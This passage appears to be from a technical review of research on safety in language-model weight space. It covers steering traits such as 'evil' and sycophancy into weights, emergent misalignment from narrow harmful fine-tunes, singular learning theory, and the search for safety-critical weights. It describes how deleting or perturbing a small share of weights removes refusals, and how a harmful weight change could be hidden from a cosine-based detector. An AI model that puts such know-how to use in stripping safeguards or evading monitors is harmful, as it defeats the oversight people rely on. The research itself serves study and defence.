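The last limitation turned out to matter. Perin and colleagues ran contrastive weight steering on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to compare it with their own method, and they tested the models on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that require written solutions. The original models scored 77 and 79. In the table, "added" means the researchers tried to induce the trait in a normal model, and "removed" means they tried to suppress it under a prompt that encouraged it.

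| Model and trait | Trait score, added (activations) | Trait score, added (weights) | Trait score, removed (activations) | Trait score, removed (weights) | GSM8K after removal (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 14 | 91 | 59 | 2 | 77 |
| Llama, hallucination | 62 | 99 | 79 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 64 | 87 | 54 | 25 | 78 |
| Qwen, evil | 9 | 66 | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 89 | 100 | 39 | 0 | 75 |
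| Qwen, sycophancy | 90 | 91 | 11 | 6 | 80 |

Weight steering controlled the trait better in every row, but twice it almost destroyed the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. In those two cases, scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by only four points and one point, so a multiple-choice check would have missed most of the damage. Removing hallucination may have made Llama avoid committing to answers, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

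The second fine-tune seems to make the subtraction both stronger and riskier. When Perin and colleagues subtracted an ordinary task vector, which uses only the fine-tune towards the trait, trait scores stayed higher in all six cases, but GSM8K scores never fell below 75.

Results from their own method suggest that the advantage over activation steering doesn't come entirely from fine-tuning. The method converts an activation-steering vector directly into a weight change, using the average inputs to each matrix and no training. This raised Llama's "evil" score to 63, compared with 14 for the original activation vector. The weight version also gave a better trade-off between trait strength and MMLU score when both methods were applied at the same layer.

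On refusals, activation steering and weight steering differ most clearly in how often the steered model refuses harmless requests. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models on prompts about crime. Activation steering and a form of contrastive weight steering limited to one type of weight matrix both raised the average refusal rate for harmful prompts from 35% to about 81%. But activation steering also made the models refuse 43% of harmless prompts, compared with 9% for weight steering. Weight steering was much less effective at making the models refuse requests for legal advice, with refusal rates between 20% and 68%.

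### Comparing a fine-tune with an "evil" direction

Fierro and Roger also tried using a trait direction to detect misalignment. They measured the cosine similarity between w and the weight difference τ from another fine-tuning run:

cos(τ, w) = τ·w / (‖τ‖ ‖w‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. We can compare three runs using w = (0, 2) from the earlier example as the "evil" direction.

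| Weight difference τ | Distance moved along w | Cosine similarity with w |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0.89 |
| (2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| (20, 2) | 2 | 0.10 |

The first run looks suspicious and the second doesn't. The third moves as far in the "evil" direction as the first, but its cosine matches the second's because most of its movement is in other directions. A long fine-tuning run on useful data could hide a harmful change in this way.

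The researchers fine-tuned models on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and on control datasets. They compared the resulting weight changes with an "evil" direction built from personality questions, and with directions built from other misaligned fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, similarity to these directions distinguished the models trained on the misalignment datasets from the controls. This method doesn't require finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave, so it might reveal behaviour that ordinary evaluations miss.

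Fierro and Roger call this evidence preliminary. They doubt that a developer could do much with a single, possibly unreliable number. They also warn that the direction may capture only misalignment that people can already recognise, since that is what the training examples contain. If a model's harmful behaviour comes from flexible reasoning while it runs, and not from a persona that training has strengthened, its weight difference might not be unusually similar to w.

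Fierro and Roger's use of control datasets is important because almost any real training data can look suspicious when compared with a random direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* measured the cosine between the first training step on various datasets and the direction that most favours misaligned answers over aligned ones. It was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. This reference direction is a gradient, not a contrastive vector like w, so the result doesn't contradict Fierro and Roger's. But it does show that harmless data can produce a similarity thousands of times above chance.

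### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If fine-tunes on different harmful topics all moved the weights the same way, one direction could represent emergent misalignment in general. The persona-subspace study examined three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Fine-tuning had changed the three models' internal activations in very similar ways, with a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of the same form.

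The changes also overlap somewhat in where they act. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment in three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model to individual attention heads. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tune. The heads could still do different things in each model, which the study treats as a separate question.

Neither result establishes a shared direction in weight space. In the two-weight network above, the changes (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) have the same effect on the output, but their cosine similarity is zero. Two fine-tunes can also produce the same change in activations by changing different weights.

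Weight arithmetic gives a more direct test, and the results in the Qwen model were weak. The persona-subspace study added together four LoRA weight differences, each from harmful training in one domain. Three of the four differences each raised the log probability of misaligned answers more on their own than the sum did. The sum raised it by 115.6, almost the same as the 115.2 from training on a harmless mixture of topics, so we can't tell from this measure whether the combined model was misaligned at all.

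Subtraction did no better, as broad misalignment did not fall when the study removed the part of each misaligned model's weight difference that corresponded to the shared activation direction. That part made up only 0.3% of the weight change, so the usual way of copying an activation direction into the weights may have missed the weight directions that fine-tuning used. All of these measurements come from one model, and they don't show whether a direction found from the weight differences themselves would work better.

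### From a direction to a region

A direction tells a developer how to move a model, whereas a region needs a boundary. The simplest way to get one from w is to choose a cut-off c and call a model safe if

w·(θ − θ₀) < c.

This half-space would be easy to check, but successful steering doesn't show that it is correct, because many directions can increase a misalignment score and finding one of them doesn't locate the boundary. Suppose the score rises by 10 points for each unit moved along either of two axes. Adding w = (0, 2) raises the score by 20 points, so w works well for steering. Moving by (3, −1) also raises it by 20 points, but the half-space test would count this change as a move towards safety because its cosine with w is −0.32.

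Steering experiments also provide no common cut-off. Perin and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest trait score while keeping the text reasonably coherent. Kasliwal and colleagues chose a separate strength for each model and type of harm, from a range of 0.1 to 3. The best evidence for a boundary is Fierro and Roger's detection test, because it checks whether w can sort models from other training runs. To define a region, the same cut-off would have to keep working on new datasets and longer runs.

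A good boundary might still apply to only one base model. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, moved task vectors between CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On a satellite-image task, the receiving model scored 49.4% before the transfer and 49.6% after it, compared with 98.7% when fine-tuned directly. The researchers tuned the scale of the added vector, which would have limited any harm from a bad one. Matching the two models' internal components before the transfer raised accuracy only to 50.1%.

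The transferred vector did contain useful information. Rinaldi and colleagues kept only the entries whose signs agreed with the second model's own task vector, and accuracy rose to 95.1%. But getting that task vector requires fine-tuning the second model, which transfer is meant to avoid. When they instead estimated the signs from one labelled example per class, accuracy was 61.9%. These were image classifiers, and nobody has shown that safety directions transfer any better. Fierro and Roger apply w only to the model it came from and to other fine-tunes of that model, so a developer would probably need to build new directions for each new base model.

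## Experiments on narrow and broad misalignment

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit its data by misbehaving only on medical questions or regardless of topic. In the most closely studied models, ordinary fine-tuning leads to broad misbehaviour. If the shape of weight space explains this, that explanation could help researchers predict other unwanted side effects of training.

### Training a model to misbehave only in medicine

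In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues first fine-tuned a chat model in the usual way on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

Adding good advice from other domains to the training data did not produce a narrowly misaligned model. Broad misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. It disappeared when the bad advice was diluted 1 to 12, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

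A direct penalty on changes in other domains worked better. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as a similar one in another domain, such as finance, and then minimised

L = L_medical + β · KL,

where L_medical is the usual training loss on the bad advice. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities differ from the chat model's, here on the rewritten examples. With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

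Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers multiplied the weight change by a larger factor. Such a model lies inside the safe threshold set, but scaling up its weight change moves it out, so a score of 0% did not guarantee that a model was narrowly misaligned. The researchers used a penalty strong enough that scaling no longer had this effect.

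They trained a narrow and a broad version of each of three kinds of fine-tune: a rank-32 LoRA, a rank-1 LoRA, and a single constant vector added to the activations at one layer. Adding the vector is equivalent to changing one layer's bias weights, so all three are movements in weight space.

### Efficiency, stability and the return to broad misalignment

Soligo and colleagues compared the solutions' efficiency by scaling each weight change up and down and measuring the loss on the medical data. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change than the broad ones to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher.

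The narrow model's higher loss is surprising, because both models give bad medical advice at similar rates. The researchers conjecture that a narrow model must first recognise a question as medical, and that rare failures to do so add a lot to its average loss. Suppose a narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of questions and 0.001 on the rest, while a broad model always gives it 0.7. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.86, but its average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the broad model. However, chat models are very good at recognising medical questions, which weakens this explanation.

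The stability test added noise to the fine-tuned parameters by the formula

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where x is the original vector or matrix and y is noise perpendicular to it. If y is as long as x, the result keeps the original length and only its direction changes. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ contains 80% of x. For a LoRA, the researchers added noise to both factors, so the product keeps only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the original change. At every noise level, the medical loss rose more for the narrow solutions.

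This noise is proportional to the size of x, so a narrow solution that needs a larger weight change also receives more noise. This may explain part of the difference. The test perturbs only the fine-tuned parameters, so it covers a small part of the weight space around each model.

When the researchers removed the penalty, the narrow models became broadly misaligned. This suggests that the narrow solution is not a separate minimum of the medical loss, since ordinary training moves away from it towards a lower loss. Conversely, adding the penalty to a broad model eventually made it narrow.

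In a 2025 talk on *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo said that these measures lack strong theoretical grounding and that the group had not validated them for prediction. All the models in the talk became broadly misaligned, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect reliably in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect can depend on details as minor as the length of the training responses.

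### Loss, distance and volume

Three properties could make training more likely to reach the broad solution. The first is a lower loss, because gradient descent moves towards lower loss. The second is a smaller weight change, because fine-tuning takes a limited number of small steps. The third is a larger volume in weight space, which would matter if training behaves somewhat like a random search among models that fit the data.

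The experiments above directly support the first two explanations. The third has the most developed mathematics, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with the loss a²b², which is zero everywhere on both axes of the plane. In the square where a and b are between −1 and 1, the weights with a loss below 0.0001 form a cross that covers 5.6% of the area. For the bowl-shaped loss a² + b², which is zero only at the origin, they form a disc that covers 0.008%, so the cross is about 700 times as large.

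For a small tolerance ε, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is approximately

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so λ = 1 for a² + b², whereas a²b² has λ = ½ and m = 2. The smaller λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapts the idea to the neighbourhood of a single trained model.

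### The free-energy formula

Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it on the training data. The updated distribution is the posterior. The free energy of a region U is the negative logarithm of its share of the posterior, up to a constant, so a lower free energy means a larger share. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give Watanabe's formula for a region around a minimum θ*:

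F(U) = nL(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss on them, and O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. Subtracting the formulas for a broad and a narrow solution gives the main terms in the log of their odds:

log(P_broad / P_narrow) ≈ n(L_narrow − L_broad) + (λ_narrow − λ_broad) log n.

If n = 6,000 and λ is 2 lower for the broad solution, the second term is 2 × 8.7 = 17.4. The table shows what happens if the narrow solution fits the data slightly better. These values are hypothetical.

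| How much lower the narrow solution's loss is | Loss term | Volume term | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +17.4 | 36 million to 1 for broad |
| 0.001 | −6 | +17.4 | 89,000 to 1 for broad |
| 0.01 | −60 | +17.4 | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 1 for narrow |

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the volume term only with log n, so with enough data the posterior favours the solution with the lower loss. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the switch happens when log(n)/n falls below the difference in loss divided by the difference in λ. If the solutions differ by 0.003 in loss and 2 in λ, this happens at about 5,800 examples. In the experiments of Soligo and colleagues, the broad solution had the lower loss, so the posterior could favour it even without an advantage in volume.

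### What the theory proves

Watanabe proved the formula for Bayesian learning as n goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the model is an analytic function of its weights, can represent the true distribution of the data exactly, and satisfies a mild bound on variance. Language models are trained by gradient descent, and *Math for AI safety* lists the connection between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as an open problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to ordinary training. A rigorous connection is an open problem even for the simplified, noisy form of gradient descent in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026).

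The theory has two further gaps when applied to emergent misalignment. The formula compares minima, but the narrow solution appears not to be a minimum of the medical loss. The theory also predicts only that solutions with a smaller λ do better on new data from the same source as the training data. For a model trained on medical questions, this prediction doesn't cover answers to general questions.

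Wang and Murfet provide some experimental evidence that gradient descent follows λ. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. A model could get a perfect score in training by checking the nesting or just by counting whether there were as many opening as closing parentheses, because the training data left out every string on which these two rules disagree. Only the nesting rule gives the right answer on the omitted strings.

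The 100 models in the original experiment had an average accuracy of 31% on the omitted examples, because most had learned to count. Wang and Murfet then added training examples designed to raise λ for one rule, while both rules still classified every training example correctly. Examples meant to make nesting more complex reduced the average accuracy to 0.4%. Examples meant to make counting more complex instead lowered λ for both rules, more so for nesting, and accuracy rose to 50%. In both cases the models shifted towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. This supports the theory, but it doesn't show that volume caused the shift, since the new examples could also have affected training in other ways.

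### Measurements of local volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volume without taking ε to zero. They start from a trained network and move in a random direction until its outputs differ from the original's by more than a set KL divergence, usually 0.01. Repeating this in many directions outlines a neighbourhood of networks that behave almost identically. The neighbourhood's local volume is the probability that a randomly initialised network would fall inside it.

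For Pythia-31M, a small language model, the estimate of this probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Such estimates are extremely sensitive to the radius of the neighbourhood. In a network with 3.4 million weights, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10 to the power of 14,700. A few unusually long directions can therefore account for almost all the volume, and random sampling rarely finds them. The researchers improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close it is to the true value.

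Their most relevant experiment compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and the other to do badly on a separate set of images while doing well on the training images. The second network ended up with a smaller local volume, even when they measured behaviour only on the training images, where the two networks performed alike. A difference in volume can therefore reveal a difference in generalisation that doesn't show in behaviour on the training images. But for much of its training, while the second network lagged behind the first, it had the larger volume, so volume also depends on how much a network has learned.

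Scherlis and Belrose think their results are broadly consistent with the idea that training favours larger regions. They doubt the strongest version, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, and prefer a weaker one, that the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to its volume.

They also found that volume shrank with the tolerance at about the rate expected for an ordinary bowl, where the exponent is half the number of weights. If the same is true of narrow and broad fine-tunes, λ will not distinguish them. Any difference in volume would then come from the curvature of the two bowls, which the free-energy formula leaves in its O(1) term. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that such lower-order terms may matter. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) includes a constant for each competing solution when it computes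 their shares of the posterior.

### A search for better-behaved solutions

Zhang and colleagues searched unsuccessfully for runs that behaved better at the same or lower training loss, trying 29 learning schedules on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. In some schedules, they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, hoping to reach different minima. In some pairs of runs, the run with lower training loss had the better alignment score. But the largest of these differences in score was small, and it shrank as they tested the models on more questions, so it was probably mostly noise.

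This is consistent with the narrow models of Soligo and colleagues, which had a higher training loss than the broad ones and so would not have counted as successes in this search.

### The same projection in activations and in weights

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tested whether blocking a small set of directions would prevent broad misalignment. He found the directions before any harmful fine-tuning, by having the chat model read the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace, out of 5,120 dimensions, for each of four domains. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

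Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the shared directions from its activations. In separate runs, he instead removed the same directions from the gradients that update the weights.

| Change to fine-tuning | Misaligned answers without the change | Misaligned answers with it | Score on the trained task with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations | 27.7% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
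| Remove the subspace from gradients | 26.7% | 26.6% | 0.82 |
| Keep only the part of the gradient in the subspace | 26.7% | 11.5% | 0.51 |

The score on the trained task was 0.90 without any of these changes. Removing a random subspace from the activations left misalignment at 27.5%, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. Adding the persona directions to the original chat model, without fine-tuning, caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

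The activation result is of limited use because the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice. The intervention may have removed its ability to represent any kind of reckless adviser. The activation and gradient results also aren't exactly comparable, because the activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient runs trained only two.

The same projection can work in activations and fail in weights. Suppose a model has a neutral activation u = ax and a "reckless" activation p = bu, where a and b are weights. Fixing b at 1 stops training from changing the only weight that writes directly to p, but training can still raise a, and p = abx rises with it. Setting p to zero during every forward pass prevents it from rising through either weight.

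In the example with x = 1, the condition p < c is simple in activation space, where it is one side of a flat boundary. In weight space it becomes ab < c, which has a curved boundary and can't be checked by looking at a or b alone. In a language model, p depends on the prompt and on many layers of weights. The safe set still exists, but the easiest way to check whether a model is in it may be to run the model and look at its activations. That could work well for monitoring, but it doesn't give a simple description of a region of weight space.

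Nadaf had more success with a subspace built from the weight changes of three misaligned models. Preventing fine-tuning from moving the weights within that subspace reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. But the share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

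The curvature in this subspace fits the distance explanation better than the volume one. Nadaf found no unusually flat directions in it. The loss rose as the square of the distance, with about seven times the total curvature of a random subspace, so a movement 2.6 times shorter has the same effect on the loss. Small weight changes in these directions therefore alter behaviour a great deal, which could make broad misalignment quick to learn. High curvature also makes the surrounding region thinner rather than larger. However, Nadaf measured the curvature around the original chat model, and testing the volume explanation requires measuring it around the narrow and broad solutions.

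### Attention heads in three misaligned models

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir traced misalignment to certain attention heads, then tested whether those heads cause it. In each of three fine-tunes of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, they replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those from the same heads in the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
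|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also transferred outputs between models for the three heads that all the fine-tunes shared. On average, the transferred outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. Heads in the same position therefore function similarly in models trained on different data. Both tests used only nine prompts.

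This is again evidence about activations, and it doesn't show that restoring the weights of five heads would repair the model. A head's output depends on both its own weights and the input it receives from earlier layers, and the replacement reverses changes in both.

### Whether misalignment is one property

All these experiments treat broad misalignment mainly as a single score. Domingues and colleagues tested how much that score leaves out, using their 104 combinations of model and dataset. For each of eight kinds of misbehaviour b, they measured the change

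Δ_b = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it. A rise from 0% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% both give 0.2, because each covers a fifth of the possible increase.

The usual score, which comes from eight open-ended questions, predicted the overall amount of misbehaviour well. Its rank correlation with the average of the eight changes was 0.84. It predicted the kind of misbehaviour less well, leaving 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The score explained 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment but only 28% in deception.

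The usual score did not reflect some changes. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of zero but raised discrimination by 0.18.

The results suggest that the fine-tunes share a general tendency to misbehave but that their profiles also differ according to the training data. The shared activation directions that Soligo and colleagues found could account for the general tendency. The differences suggest that harmful datasets do not all move a model along one line from safe to misaligned, because a single number would then determine the whole profile. The profiles were more alike at the highest scores, perhaps because behaviours that are already common have little room to differ.

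A safe region would then need a separate limit for each behaviour:

{ θ : s_b(θ) < c_b for every b }.

This is the overlap of eight threshold sets, so a model can leave it by crossing any one of their boundaries. A direction that measures the distance to one boundary may give little information about the distance to the others.

The base model matters at least as much as the choice of behaviours. Averaged over the thirteen datasets, the overall change ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of the change in Ministral may be due to lost ability, since the model's capability scores fell by 6.7 percentage points. In Qwen3.8-27B, the LoRA modified the attention matrices in only 16 of 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism to combine information across tokens. Qwen might therefore have changed so little because this kind of fine-tuning could move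 its weights only in certain directions, rather than because the safe region around it is wider.

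## Experiments that look for the weights responsible for safety

Many researchers instead use "region" to mean the safety-critical weights inside one model. Some look for individual weights or neurons, and others look for directions of weight change.

If a model's refusals depend on a small share of its weights, as long as the others stay near their current values, then the safe models nearby form a simple region, and a developer could check a fine-tuned model by reading those few weights. A developer could test this by freezing the safety-critical weights and fine-tuning the others, which should not make the model unsafe.

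### Scoring single weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues borrowed two scores from pruning, which makes models smaller by deleting weights. SNIP estimates how much deleting a weight W would change the loss L on harmful requests paired with refusals:

I(W) = |W · ∂L/∂W|.

A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.1, twice as much as a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1. The other score, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input to estimate how much removing the weight would change the layer's output.

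Deleting the top-scoring weights from Llama-2-7B-chat destroyed its safety, but average accuracy on six standard tests also fell, from 58% to about 35%. Three of these tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score 37.5%. To separate safety from general ability, the researchers also scored the weights on ordinary instructions. They then kept only the weights in the top q% for safety that were not in the top p% for ordinary use:

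S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p).

Deleting less than 3% of the weights, chosen this way, raised attack success to nearly 100% and left accuracy above 50%, though a model at 50% has lost about two-fifths of its margin over guessing. The researchers also tried deleting directions, which reduced accuracy less. They split each layer's output into ranked components and removed the safety components that were perpendicular to the ordinary ones. In one setting, attack success was 71% under normal use and above 90% under two kinds of attack, while accuracy was 58%.

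They also ran the freezing test, fine-tuning the model on Alpaca's harmless instructions while holding the top safety weights fixed. The table gives attack success rates.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

A developer therefore can't tell whether a fine-tuned copy of this model is safe by examining even the top-scoring half of the weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

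Deleting a weight and freezing it can give different results, as the earlier two-weight product ab shows. Deleting b sets the product to zero, but if b is frozen, training can still change the product by changing a. A deletion experiment can therefore find weights that are necessary for safety without finding all the weights that can undo it.

### Neurons, layers and LoRA matrices

Later methods look for larger units, or for entries in LoRA matrices. Li and colleagues describe three of them.

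| Method | Unit | How it selects them | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices | Removing them changes the model's internal state most, across all the harmful requests | Removing them destroys safety, and training only them improves it |
| SafeLayer | A block of middle layers | Harmful and ordinary requests start to look different there, and scaling the layers changes how often the model refuses | Freezing them preserves safety during fine-tuning |
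| NLSR | Entries of LoRA matrices | They are the largest entries after safety training and rank reduction | Repairing them restores safety after harmful fine-tuning |

Another approach compares a neuron's activation in a safety-trained model with its activation in the base model. *SafeSeek* (2026) writes the score as

S = E |σ(k·x_safe) − σ(k·x_base)|,

where k is the neuron's incoming weights, σ is its activation function, x_safe and x_base are the inputs it receives in the two models, and E is the average over harmful requests. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that safety neurons are sparse, effective and consistent across trials, but that they overlap heavily with the neurons responsible for helpfulness.

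The same k appears in both terms of the formula, so a neuron can get a high score because earlier layers send it different inputs, even if its own weights haven't changed. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* cites evidence that one common form of safety training suppresses the activity of toxicity-related neurons while barely changing their weights. The weights of safety neurons are therefore not necessarily the ones that differ between a safe model and an unsafe one.

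### A score based on behaviour

The strongest recent case for safety-critical weights comes from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They replace the loss with a behavioural score S(θ), the average probability that a judge model assigns to a response being safe. Each weight's "expected safety impact" is

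ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|.

Here σ(θᵢ) is a standard deviation calculated from the model's weights and used to estimate how far fine-tuning will move θᵢ. Sampling discrete tokens would block the gradient, so the researchers replace each token with a smooth mixture of tokens. The score ranks weights by how quickly a typical change to each one would move the model towards or away from the boundary of the threshold set.

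The experiment tested the ranking by adding noise to the top-ranked 1% of weights and measuring how often attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-instruct | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

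An attack counted as successful only if the response fully carried out the harmful request, so gibberish could not inflate these figures. However, the comparison doesn't include general ability, so it can't show whether the effect is specific to safety.

Training only the top 1% of weights was also nearly as effective as training all of them. The Llama-3-8B base model, which has had no safety training, complied with 41.2% of the HarmBench requests. After safety training, the rate was 5.2% when only the top 1% of weights could change, 4.0% when all of them could, and 32.7% when a random 1% could.

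For the reverse problem of keeping a safe model safe, Qi and colleagues trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. Llama-3-8B-instruct's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 71.1% to 78.0%, while the attack success rate rose only from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% of weights gave nearly the same accuracy but raised the attack success rate to 26.1%.

This freezing test appears to have succeeded, with 90% of the weights frozen, compared with at most 67% in the earlier experiment. The condition is simple in the sense that it is easy to check whether those weights have changed, but it is far from confining safety to a few coordinates. It also leaves about 800 million weights free in a model of this size. The researchers fine-tuned on news classification, medical questions and mathematics, so they did not test whether training those free weights on harmful data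 could make the model unsafe.

The location of the top-scoring weights depends on the architecture. In ordinary transformers, many are in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of the attention heads. In mixture-of-experts models, they are concentrated in the experts of the late layers. Knowing where these weights are in one kind of model may therefore be of little help in finding them in another.

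### Whether different data lead to the same weights

Li and colleagues propose three criteria for safety-critical weights:

- **Reliability:** changing or constraining the weights changes the model's safety.
- **Locality:** doing so leaves its other abilities alone.
- **Convergent identifiability:** different sets of harmful requests lead to the same weights.

Earlier work had mostly tested the first two. To test the third, they ran each method on ten datasets and measured overlap as intersection over union, the number of weights on every list divided by the number on at least one:

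IoU = |S₁ ∩ … ∩ S₁₀| / |S₁ ∪ … ∪ S₁₀|.

For example, suppose three datasets select weights {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 6}. All three lists contain weights 1 and 2, and together they contain six weights, so the IoU is 2/6 = 0.33. If weights 1 and 5 also matter for ordinary tasks, removing them from the lists leaves {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4, 6}. These share one weight out of four, so the IoU falls to 0.25.

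For each method, the researchers used one dataset from the original paper and sampled nine others from a different collection of harmful requests or, for NLSR, from another part of the same collection. The ranges below cover the models and cut-offs they tried.

| Method | IoU of the ten lists | IoU without weights used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
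| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR on Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

These overlaps are low for an intrinsic property of a model, but they are far above chance. For SNIP's top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-chat, the IoU was 0.29, whereas the expected IoU for ten random lists of that length is about 10⁻¹⁹. An IoU of 0.29 means that a substantial part of each list, between 31% and 80%, appears on all ten.

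Much of that core may have little to do with safety. SNIP and Wanda both multiply a weight's score by its size, which is the same for every dataset, so large weights tend to score highly whatever the requests are about. When Li and colleagues removed the top 2% of weights for ordinary tasks from the SNIP lists, the IoU fell from 0.29 to 0.18, so the lists overlap less on the weights a developer would most want to identify.

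The value of 0.01 for NLSR may have a different explanation. NLSR selects entries of the separate LoRA factors A and B instead of their product. Different pairs of factors can have the same product, so two training runs could produce the same weight change and still have the largest entries of A and B in different places.

The choice of data also affects which weights are identified. The researchers applied SafeNeuron to Llama-3-8B-instruct, starting with the original dataset and then adding nine samples from a single collection, one at a time. The overlap seemed to settle, with the last sample reducing it by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last reduced the overlap by 23.7%. They also built datasets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. Datasets with more similar topics gave more similar weights for SNIP and Wanda, with correlations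 of 0.51 to 0.77, but the relationship was weak for SafeNeuron.

The researchers reproduced the first step of SafeLayer but not the second. In the first step, harmful and ordinary requests began to produce different activations in roughly the same middle layers on all ten datasets. The second step finds the exact block of layers by scaling layers up or down and counting how many harmless requests the model refuses. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human reader. Their counts did not match the published ones. In Llama-2, the refusal count peaked at several layers between 16 and 29, depending on the dataset, which contradicts the assumption of a single block.

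### Projecting fine-tunes onto an alignment subspace

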